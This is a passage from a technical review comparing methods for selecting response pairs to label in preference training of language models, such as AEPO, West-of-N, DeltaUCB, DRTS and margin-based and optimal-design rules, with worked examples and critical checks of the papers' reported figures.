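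AEPO is meant for communities that can supply only a few labels, and one experiment comes closer to that setting. Jinnai and Honda used JCommonsenseMorality, a set of Japanese sentences with human labels for whether the act described is wrong by commonsense morality in Japan. They took 800 sentences as training prompts and 500 as test prompts, each with an instruction to judge whether the sentence contains a moral or ethical error. CALM2, a Japanese chat model with seven billion parameters, wrote the responses.

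People supplied the correct answers but did not read the responses. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored each response from 1 to 10, with the correct answer included in its input. The 27-billion-parameter version scored the trained models in the same way. AEPO at λ = 0.5 and 1 did better than random pairs and than West-of-N with N = 4 and 8. The results appear only in a bar chart, and all the win rates are below 58%.

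The scores may reflect more than moral agreement. The instructions required a response to match the human label, but they also directed Gemma to consider its helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail. A model could improve its score by writing more fully without getting better at the moral judgement.

A more basic difficulty is that when nearly all of a model's candidates are wrong, two typical ones will probably both be wrong, and with k = 2 the annotator can only choose between them. One published example shows this with a sentence about drinking your own coffee in a café, whose human label is "wrong". AEPO at λ = 0.5 selected a short answer that the act is not wrong and a long one that it is not necessarily wrong. The short answer became the chosen response, so DPO trained the model towards a judgement that contradicts the human label. At λ = 1, the chosen response was a long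 answer that it depends, and the rejected one said that the sentence gave too little information to decide. West-of-N with a larger N at least has more chances to include a correct answer.

### Reusing the data to train another model

Jinnai and Honda also tested whether a second model could use the labelled pairs they had selected from Mistral's AlpacaFarm responses. They trained Dolly, a smaller model with three billion parameters, on those pairs. "Typical" here means typical of Mistral, and Dolly might write quite different answers.

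When Eurus was the judge, AEPO at λ = 1 had a win rate of 54.0%, compared with 52.1% for the best random pairs and 51.7% for West-of-N with N = 4. At λ = 0 its win rate was 50.0%, so training brought no improvement by this measure. Results under the other reward models are less favourable to AEPO. Under PairRM, random pairs at p = 0.9 have a win rate of 54.1% and AEPO at λ = 1 has 53.9%. Under OASST, the two methods are also almost level if the random pairs come from p = 0.8. Jinnai and Honda report no repeat runs for Dolly. The data are evidently usable for a second model, but it is less clear that AEPO's pairs are better for it than random ones.

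### How much depends on the settings

The main AlpacaFarm runs used LoRA with rank 64. The rank sets the size of the added matrices, and so how much the training can change the model. Jinnai and Honda also ran each rule once at rank 32 and once at rank 128. AEPO at λ = 1 led West-of-N with N = 4 by 1.4 points at rank 32 and 2.1 at rank 64, as scored by Eurus. At rank 128, AEPO scored 63.6% and West-of-N 63.7%, and even the best value of λ put AEPO only 0.2 points ahead.

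Almost everything also worked best at rank 128. West-of-N with N = 4 improved by more than five points from rank 64 to rank 128, over twice AEPO's lead at rank 64. A developer who could train the larger matrices would probably use them, and would then have little reason to prefer AEPO to West-of-N. AEPO still beat random pairs by three points or more on Eurus at this rank, but on OASST, random pairs at p = 0.9 had a win rate of 66.0% and AEPO at λ = 1 only 64.4%. Jinnai and Honda state that AEPO outperforms West-of-N at either rank. At rank 128, this holds for the reward scores if one picks the best λ for each judge. They did not try training all of the model's weights.

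They also replaced the DPO loss with hinge loss and KTO loss at rank 32. These results appear to contain a copying error. AEPO's OASST scores and win rates are identical to the last digit for all three losses at all four values of λ, while those for random pairs and West-of-N differ between losses. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical results. AEPO's PairRM figures are also suspiciously similar.

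The Eurus figures vary, so this comparison uses them. AEPO at λ = 1 scores 58.1% with the DPO loss, 58.5% with hinge loss and 58.8% with KTO loss, between one and two points above the best competing rule in each case. At λ = 0.5, AEPO does worse than the best random pairs with all three losses, although this setting was by far the best on helpfulness and harmlessness. Whether AEPO helps at all may therefore depend on the choice of λ.

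Another check replaced the embedding distance with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, or BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity between texts. All three versions of AEPO had higher average Eurus scores than random pairs and West-of-N with N = 4. But AEPO with embeddings scored 1,151.5 in this table and 1,105.0 in the main results, for what should be the same configuration, a difference of about three times the standard deviation between runs. The scores for the two competing rules match the main results, so this table probably overstates AEPO's advantage. The check still suggests that AEPO doesn't depend on one particular embedding model.

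Jinnai and Honda also tested the AlpacaFarm models on four standard benchmarks to see whether the training had helped or harmed other abilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, AEPO scored 49.7 at λ = 0.5 but 44.3 at λ = 1, with standard errors of about 1.5. The SFT model scored 43.0, random pairs led to 46.4 and West-of-N with N = 8 to 49.4. The recommended setting, λ = 1, therefore improved on the SFT model less than half as much as random pairs or West-of-N did. Jinnai and Honda conclude that AEPO scores slightly higher than West-of-N on everything except ARC, a set of school science questions. That fairly describes the results at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 1 AEPO is behind West-of-N on three of the four benchmarks and ahead only on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

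Replication by another group would help a lot with such inconsistencies, but a brief search found none from 2025 or 2026. Related methods from that period test different ideas. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) scores the candidates with a reward, then takes the most unusual of the good responses as chosen and the least unusual of the bad ones as rejected. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects responses that differ from the data already labelled, as measured by their effect on the model in training.

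### Diversity or quality gap?

Even if we accept the AlpacaFarm results, it is unclear why AEPO's pairs are better. The most informative setting is λ = 0, where AEPO often selects near-duplicates. Its win rate in that setting was 55.3%, lower than with random pairs, and the setting had no effect on Dolly, so a model evidently learns little from near-duplicate pairs.

However, two near-duplicates are also about equally good, so the poor result at λ = 0 is equally consistent with diversity itself mattering and with only the quality gap mattering. Results at larger values of λ are ambiguous for the same reason, since two very different answers are more likely to differ in quality than two similar ones.

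Jinnai and Honda report the average reward of the responses that AEPO selects, but not the quality gap between the responses in each pair. The average reward is higher for AEPO than for random pairs and increases with the number of candidates. The gap can't be worked out from this average, because two responses with rewards of 3 and 3 have the same average as two with rewards of 1 and 5. The higher average also means that AEPO's pairs may work better because both responses are better. In 2024, Jinnai and Honda noted earlier findings that DPO learns more when the rejected response has a low reward, and left building this into the objective to future work.

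The evidence for the other half of the objective, representativeness, is weaker. Jinnai and Honda argue that both halves matter because a moderate λ does better than a low or a high one. On AlpacaFarm, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the Eurus score by half a point, with a standard deviation of about one point at λ = 2, while the PairRM results favor λ = 2. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the moderate value ranks last by Eurus's scores. No run tested representativeness directly by dropping the term altogether. The closest comparison is coreset selection, which also pairs dissimilar responses but doesn't reward typical ones. It scored 57.7%, about the same as random pairs, so dissimilarity alone may not be enough.

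Much of this could be settled without new labels. OASST had already scored all 128 candidates for the largest West-of-N run on AlpacaFarm, so the quality gap in every AEPO pair can be found by subtracting one score from the other. One could then train on random pairs with the same gaps and see whether AEPO still performs better. If it didn't, diversity would be just an indirect way of finding two responses of unequal quality.

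## Labelling pairs with a wide gap in quality

If AEPO works mainly because dissimilar answers tend to differ in quality, a developer might do better to look for the quality gap directly. On this view, a model learns most from a pair when one response is clearly better than the other, even if neither is typical of the model or particularly good. When the gap is wide, the label is reliable, and the responses probably also differ in ways that matter. Two equally good answers about the wine stain may differ only in tone, and DPO would still push the model towards whichever one the annotator happened to pick. However, a developer can't know how wide the gap is until someone has judged the responses.

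### West-of-N as a way to avoid wrong labels

Pace and colleagues developed West-of-N to improve reward models, and did not use DPO in their experiments. They trained a preference model on half of the human comparisons in a dataset, used it to label new responses to the prompts in the other half, and then trained a reward model on both sets of labels. Such self-training can pass the first model's mistakes on to the second. The first model is most likely to mislabel pairs that are close in quality, so Pace and colleagues kept only the responses it scored best and worst for each prompt.

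On summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model trained on half of the human labels agreed with held-out human judgements 70.9% of the time. Adding model-made labels on two random responses per prompt lowered agreement to 70.2%, and pairing the best response with a random one lowered it to 69.5%. Pairing the best response with the worst raised agreement to 72.5%. Pace and colleagues report that their largest improvement was about 2.3%, compared with about 1% that earlier researchers got from doubling the human data.

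They also prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then with enough candidates the best and worst responses are in the right order with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.1, that probability is at least 80%. The proof assumes that the language model could write some pair of responses that people would rank with near certainty.

This argument is about label accuracy and applies when a model supplies the labels. A person who compares two close answers doesn't repeat the model's mistakes, and Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs may still be useful when people label them. So their results don't show that a wide gap is better for a developer who pays human annotators.

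### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make a stronger claim: the gap (the "delta") can be enough to improve a model even when both responses are no better than what it already writes. Let μ(x, y) be the quality of response y to prompt x. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with μ(x, y_c) greater than μ(x, y_r), for which two things hold:

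- The chosen response is no better than the model's current output, so that training the model to imitate it does harm or at best nothing.
- Preference optimisation on the pair nevertheless makes the model better than the chosen response.

Their simplest test defines quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, wrote 5.9 of them on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, because the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average hardly changed. The pairs with different counts evidently taught the model to add headings, but not how many to use.

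The effect was much smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference instead lowered it to 63.2.

The most practical experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training an assistant. It collects responses from strong models to 271,000 prompts and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model, but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, without judging either. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data.

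Model size is only a rough guide to which response is better. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the same pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, so the disagreements did not visibly hurt performance.

### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues then trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average gap between the paired models' scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response also mattered less once it matched that of the model being trained.

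Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. This can happen with DPO because its loss depends only on the margin between the two. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

They also study a simplified case mathematically. Suppose that each model is a linear classifier, represented by a direction in space, and that its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one. The student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher over those of a worse one. This moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and those of the student, the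 better teacher and the worse teacher. The student initially improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

Here $e_0$ is the error in the student's direction, meaning the part perpendicular to the correct direction, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves even though it is already better than both teachers. For a student at 0.95, the first term is only about 0.02. Training any student for too long also teaches it the teachers' errors. Language models are not linear classifiers, so this only shows how delta learning could work.

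A method that needs no annotations is attractive to a developer with a small annotation budget, but it assumes that the larger model is better by the standards of the people whose preferences count. This assumption probably holds for mathematics and following instructions. It is much less certain for judgements such as the Japanese moral ones that Jinnai and Honda used, because a model with three billion parameters may not be closer to local opinion than one with half as many.

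### Predicting the gap before paying for a label

ActiveUltraFeedback, the method of Melikidze and colleagues, keeps the annotator but tries to predict which two responses will turn out to be far apart. It processes 64 prompts at a time:

1. Each of 30 models writes a response to every prompt. The models come from 12 families and have between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters.
2. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks predicts the reward of each response. The average of the 20 predictions is the estimate r, and their standard deviation σ measures uncertainty, since the networks tend to disagree about responses unlike those already labelled. The lower and upper bounds are r − βσ and r + βσ, with β set to 1 or 2.
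3. A selection rule uses these numbers to pick two of the 30 responses.
4. An annotator judges the pair. In the experiments this was Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, which scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far, and the next 64 prompts follow.

The 20 networks receive a vector rather than the text itself. The vector comes from a reward model that the Skywork-Reward-V2 project had already trained on preference data. The ensemble therefore starts with a good deal of information about what people like, which the count of new labels doesn't include. The early predictions would probably be worse in a language or field that this reward model handles badly.

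Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules. Suppose that four models have answered the question about the wine stain, and let β = 1:

| Answer | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: salt and cold water | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| B: the same in other words | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| C: vinegar | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| D: throw the shirt away | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

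DeltaUCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") picks the pair with the largest gap the bounds allow. It takes the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound, as long as they are different responses. Here it picks C and D, whose gap could be as large as 2.5 + 1.4 = 3.9. A and D have a larger predicted gap, but their actual gap could be at most 3.6. The label on C and D also shows whether vinegar is as good as it might be.

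Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) instead draws a random value for each response between that response's bounds and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws a new set of values and takes the response with the lowest, redrawing if that is the same response. In this example, D always has the lowest value, and it is paired with A about 68% of the time and with B and C about 16% of the time each. DRTS therefore usually picks a pair with a wide predicted gap but sometimes tries an uncertain response.

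Melikidze and colleagues compare these with three rules from research on duelling bandits, where the task is to find the best option by repeatedly comparing two at a time. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, here B and C. Double Thompson sampling takes the response with the highest value in each of two draws, so it selects two of A, B and C. MaxMinLCB finds the response that does best in the worst case and pairs it with the response that could plausibly do best against it, which gives A and C. None of these rules ever picks D, because they are designed to find the best response or the least certain comparison.

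### What the selected pairs were worth

Melikidze and colleagues applied each rule to about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used the resulting pairs to train the same Tülu 3 SFT model as Geng and colleagues. The DPO column gives the model's average gain on four benchmarks over its starting score of 0.506, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, for separate reward models trained on the same kinds of pairs. The average gap is the mean difference between the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

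| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average gap | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four, paired with a random one of the others | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
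| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 1.62 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With DPO, every rule with an average gap above 1.6 gained at least 0.111, and every rule with a gap below 1 gained at most 0.046. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others nearly as good, and their rejected responses averaged 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. Among the four rules with wide gaps, widening the gap further brought no benefit, and the rule with the narrowest gap did best. That fits the levelling off that Geng and colleagues found. Their threshold of 0.55 doesn't carry over, because their average includes many pairs in which the smaller model wrote the better response, whereas in the random pairs here the chosen response is always the higher-scoring one.

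The two-model heuristic ranks first only because of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers to everyday requests. Excluding that benchmark, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for the heuristic and 0.036 for random pairs. DRTS still gains more than twice as much as random selection, but its absolute lead over random selection is much smaller than when AlpacaEval 2 is included.

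For reward models, by contrast, random pairs do nearly as well as DRTS, and the two-model heuristic does far worse than every other method. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety, meaning responses from many different models, matters more than a quality gap for reward models, while DPO depends mainly on the gap. In the two-model data, the chosen response always comes from the same large model and the rejected one from the same small model, so a reward model may learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of how good it is. A wide gap does no harm in itself, since pairing the best and worst of all 30 gave a gain of +0.318.

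The gains for reward models are less reliable than those for DPO. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the +0.278 for random pairs in the main table. DeltaUCB's gain of +0.339 in the main table is about five standard deviations above its five-seed average. The DPO gains also fell, to +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, but remained more than twice the gain from random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the rules' settings separately for DPO and for reward models, and chose them by their scores on the same benchmarks they report, which may have raised the figures in the main table.

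### Fewer pairs, but not with every training method

With DPO, models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human label, 10,000 pairs would cost $13,000 and 60,000 would cost $78,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to do as well as those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

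This method needs fewer labels but more computation. Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, scoring them all in advance with the judge took another 600, and selecting the pairs took 32. Scoring every response in advance made it easier to run many experiments, but scoring only the two selected responses would take about 40 hours. Generating the responses for 10,000 prompts would take roughly 100 hours.

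With DPO, DRTS also beat random pairs on three other collections of prompts, gaining between 0.088 and 0.107, while random pairs gained between 0.033 and 0.052. The advantage was smaller when Melikidze and colleagues tried IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO with different loss functions. DRTS led random pairs by 0.081 with DPO, by 0.035 with IPO and by 0.015 with SimPO, which is no more than the variation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO gained 0.166, more than any rule achieved with DPO on the same prompts. They needed a large dataset to do so, so selection still helps when labels are scarce. But the apparent general need for wide gaps may partly reflect a weakness of DPO, at least with the settings used here.

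One further experiment returns to the question of diversity. Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS with smaller groups of models and DPO:

| Models that wrote the candidates | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| The 15 largest | +0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| The 5 largest and the 5 smallest | +0.090 |

They take this as evidence that diversity matters more than the number of models, but it is at least as good evidence that the quality gap matters. Fifteen large models probably all write good answers, so DRTS has no weak response to pick, while five large and five small models provide a wide gap for nearly every prompt. As with AEPO, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

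### When the gap is too wide

The main objection to seeking the widest gap comes from Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled many responses from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and trained the model with DPO on the best and worst. Taking more samples should widen the gap by giving a better chosen response and a worse rejected one. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Three other models also showed no steady improvement.

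To find out which part of the range causes the problem, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They then picked seven responses: the worst, the best, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These form 21 pairs, so they built a dataset for each pair and trained each of the four models on every dataset. The pair that worked best in most cases had the μ + 2σ response as the chosen one and the μ − 2σ response as the rejected one.

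A further set of runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 400 responses per prompt, shows the pattern clearly. The entries are length-corrected win rates in percent, and the model scored about 24% before training:

| Rejected response | Chosen: the best of 400 | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| The worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
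| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Pairs with narrow gaps do badly here, as the view in this section predicts, although some researchers support the opposite finding, that small margins are the useful ones. The worst response is also a poor choice for the rejected one. Replacing it with a response at μ − 2σ adds seven points when the chosen response is the best of 400. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, which gives a win rate a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the exact ranking of the middle rows is uncertain. The best rejected responses seem to lie in a broad region from μ down to μ − 2σ.

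Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting for the poor results of pairing the best response with the worst. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected difference between the best and worst of $n$ responses grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They put this difference into the DPO loss and argue that it flattens the sigmoid, which leaves little to learn. That derivation is doubtful because the DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, so a wide gap in those scores does not flatten the sigmoid by itself. The derivation also applies equally to the best and worst responses, but in the experiment only the worst response did clear damage.

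A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often obviously broken, such as being cut off or repeating itself. The model can learn to rank such a pair correctly without learning much about what separates a good answer from a mediocre one. This would also explain why the best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues tracked. Jinnai and Honda had suspected that the highest-scoring of 128 responses might be the degenerate one in their West-of-N runs, but these results suggest that it is the lowest-scoring one.

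The practical recipe pairs the best of n responses with the worst of five random ones. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it would average about μ − 1.2σ. Judging by the table, this difference hardly matters, since performance with the recipe rose in all four models as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

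The recipe needs a reward model good enough to rank all the candidates, since paying people to judge 200 responses per prompt is impractical. An annotator who reads eight responses will seldom see one as bad as the worst of 400, so the objection matters little for West-of-N with a small N. It is more serious for rules like DRTS and DeltaUCB, which can search any number of candidates for the worst one without needing more labels. Melikidze and colleagues gave these rules 30 candidates per prompt, and no one has tested them with several hundred.

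## Labelling pairs the model is unsure about, or pairs drawn at random

Choosing pairs with wide quality gaps means choosing pairs whose labels are easy to guess. In active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples to label, the usual advice is to avoid paying for labels that can be predicted. If one response recommends salt and cold water and the other recommends throwing the shirt away, an annotator who prefers the first adds almost no information.

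### How much a label can reveal

The Bradley-Terry model makes this argument exact. Let Δ be the difference in reward between two responses and p = σ(Δ) the probability that the annotator prefers the first. As a function of Δ, the log-probability of the label has slope 1 − p if the annotator prefers the first response and −p otherwise. The average squared slope is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity:

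$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information one label gives about the difference in reward between two responses is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeller prefers the first response. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. When the difference is 3, the better response wins 95% of the time and the information is only 0.045, so estimating the difference equally precisely would take about 5.5 times as many labels as for an evenly matched pair.

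However, a predicted probability near one half can have two causes. The responses may be equally good, in which case another annotator's answer will be as random as the last one's. Or the developer may not yet have enough labels to tell which is better, and only this kind of uncertainty goes away with more labels. The predicted probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so some selection rules also take into account how reliable the prediction is.

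### Rules for finding uncertain pairs

The simplest rule is to label the pair with the smallest predicted margin, which is the difference between the two predicted rewards. Another is to train an ensemble of reward models and label the pair on which they disagree most. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the two by subtracting the predicted margin from the uncertainty in that margin.

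The rules can pick three different pairs from the same four answers. Take the predicted rewards from the DeltaUCB example: 2.0 ± 0.2 for A (salt and cold water), 1.8 ± 0.3 for B (the same in other words), 1.0 ± 1.5 for C (vinegar) and −1.0 ± 0.4 for D (throw the shirt away). If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

| Pair | Predicted margin | Uncertainty of the margin | Uncertainty minus margin |
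|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | **0.2** | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| B, C | 0.8 | 1.53 | **0.73** |
| A, C | 1.0 | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| C, D | 2.0 | **1.55** | −0.45 |
| B, D | 2.8 | 0.50 | −2.30 |
| A, D | 3.0 | 0.45 | −2.55 |

A and B have the smallest margin, but they give the same advice. C and D have the largest uncertainty, although vinegar is very probably the better idea. Zhao and Jun's rule selects B and C, the pair whose label is most likely to reverse the predicted order.

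### Small margins with DPO

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known evidence for choosing pairs with small margins. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning and a first round of DPO, using 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The resulting model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. For each of the 28 possible pairs per prompt, they computed the absolute value of the implicit margin, which is the margin inside the DPO loss. They ignored its sign because they didn't yet know which response the annotator would choose. PairRM then labelled the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses, which served as a random pair. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained on the smallest-margin pairs did better than those trained on random pairs, which did better than those trained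 on the largest-margin pairs. Yang and colleagues also ranked the pairs across prompts, and found that adding the remaining 5,000 pairs to the 15,000 with the smallest margins made the trained model worse.

The implicit margin contained only a little information about the labels. The model's own ranking agreed with PairRM on about 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin ones.

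Over three rounds of generating, labelling and training, small-margin selection kept improving the model, while random selection helped for a round or two and then did harm. Yang and colleagues also recommend spending more of the budget in early rounds, since a better model then writes the later responses. They compared three ways to spread 30,000 prompts:

| Prompts per round | Win rate judged by PairRM | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
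|---|---|---|
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 each time | 19.6 | 13.1 |
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1 | 12.1 |

Win rates in this range have a standard error of a little over one point. The reasoning is plausible, but the table barely supports it, and an even split does slightly better with PairRM.

A bigger worry is that people may mislabel close pairs. This experiment treated PairRM's verdict as correct however close the two responses were, so a close pair could not receive a wrong label. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) reports that many standard preference pairs contain responses too similar in quality for annotators to tell apart, and that forcing a choice adds noise. It proposes letting annotators declare a tie and training on the ties as well. Close pairs may also take longer to judge, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every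 pair costs the same to label.

### Exploring with an uncertain reward model

The most striking claims come from work using ensembles. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports high performance with far fewer queries from applying double Thompson sampling to a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The method improved only the reward model and left the language model fixed.

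In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) train the reward model and the language model together. A Gemma model with nine billion parameters responds to 64 prompts at a time, and a simulated annotator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro compares two responses to each. Both models then update before the next batch. Several small networks on top of the reward model measure uncertainty, which the method uses to choose the two responses. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched conventional training on 200,000. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

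The tenfold saving doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two methods differ in many other ways. The conventional method takes all its responses from the SFT model, fits the reward model once and then trains the language model. The new method learns continually from fresh responses and adds a small constant to the training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed. A fair test of selection compares the new method with Asghari and colleagues' own online variant, which has those features but labels two of 16 responses at random. They also tried updating the language model without a reward model, as DPO does, but could not make that approach competitive.

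### Optimal design

Margins and ensembles score each pair separately, while methods from optimal design, a branch of statistics, choose a set of comparisons that together make the estimate as certain as possible. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with unknown weights θ, and let z be the difference between two responses' features, so that Δ = θ·z. A label on that pair adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix, whose inverse approximates the remaining uncertainty about θ. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty. A G-optimal design minimizes the uncertainty of the least certain prediction.

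The factor z changes the advice to label evenly matched pairs. Two copies of the same answer are perfectly matched, but z is zero and the label adds nothing. With a single feature, scaled so that its weight is 1, the information about the weight is Δ²p(1 − p):

| Reward difference | Probability that the better response wins | Information about the difference | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
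| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |

The most informative pair is therefore one in which the better response wins about 92% of the time. Even odds are most informative only if the feature difference is held fixed. Real responses differ in many features at once, some of them irrelevant to quality, so 92% is not a practical target. But the calculation shows how a fairly wide gap can be more informative than a narrow one, and why the widest gap need not be best.

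### Getting every pair in the right order

Zhao and Jun start from a fixed collection of pairs and want to predict the preferred response in each. They object that D- and G-optimal designs depend only on the width of each confidence interval. If the interval for a reward difference runs from 1 to 5, the preferred response is already clear, whereas a much narrower interval from −0.2 to 0.3 leaves it undecided because the interval includes zero.

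One example of the saving uses d pairs that have no features in common. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs about d/ε² labels because it spreads them almost evenly across the pairs. The greedy rule from the four-answer example needs about d + 1/ε² because it stops labelling a pair once the better response is clear. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200.

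A second, more elaborate algorithm comes with a guarantee. The main term in the number of labels it needs is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda} \max_{z} \frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta)^2}$$

Here λ is the share of labels that each pair receives and $H_\lambda$ is the resulting information matrix. The fraction compares the variance of a predicted difference with the square of the true difference, and λ is chosen to minimize the largest such fraction. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any reliable method. ρ* is at most about 3 times the corresponding term in that bound if no reward difference is above 3, and at most about 50 times if differences go up to 6.

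Experiments on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data trained a linear reward model on embeddings from a frozen Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. The reward model was consistently more accurate when the greedy rule chose the training pairs than when they were chosen at random or by any of four other rules. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while small-margin selection started slowly and caught up. The greedy rule's reward model was also better at picking the best of eight responses, as scored by two larger reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error.

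A synthetic test shows how selecting pairs by margin alone can fail. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small reward margins and shared the same unusual feature direction. Small-margin selection used its labels on these 40, which gave little information about the other 60, and it settled far fewer pairs than any other method.

The objective is questionable for aligning a language model. When two responses differ in reward by 0.1, people prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, so predicting the wrong order does very little harm. Yet determining their order can take hundreds of labels, and the theory assumes that the same pair can be labelled repeatedly. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model, and they leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the final result.

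### Designing comparisons for the final model

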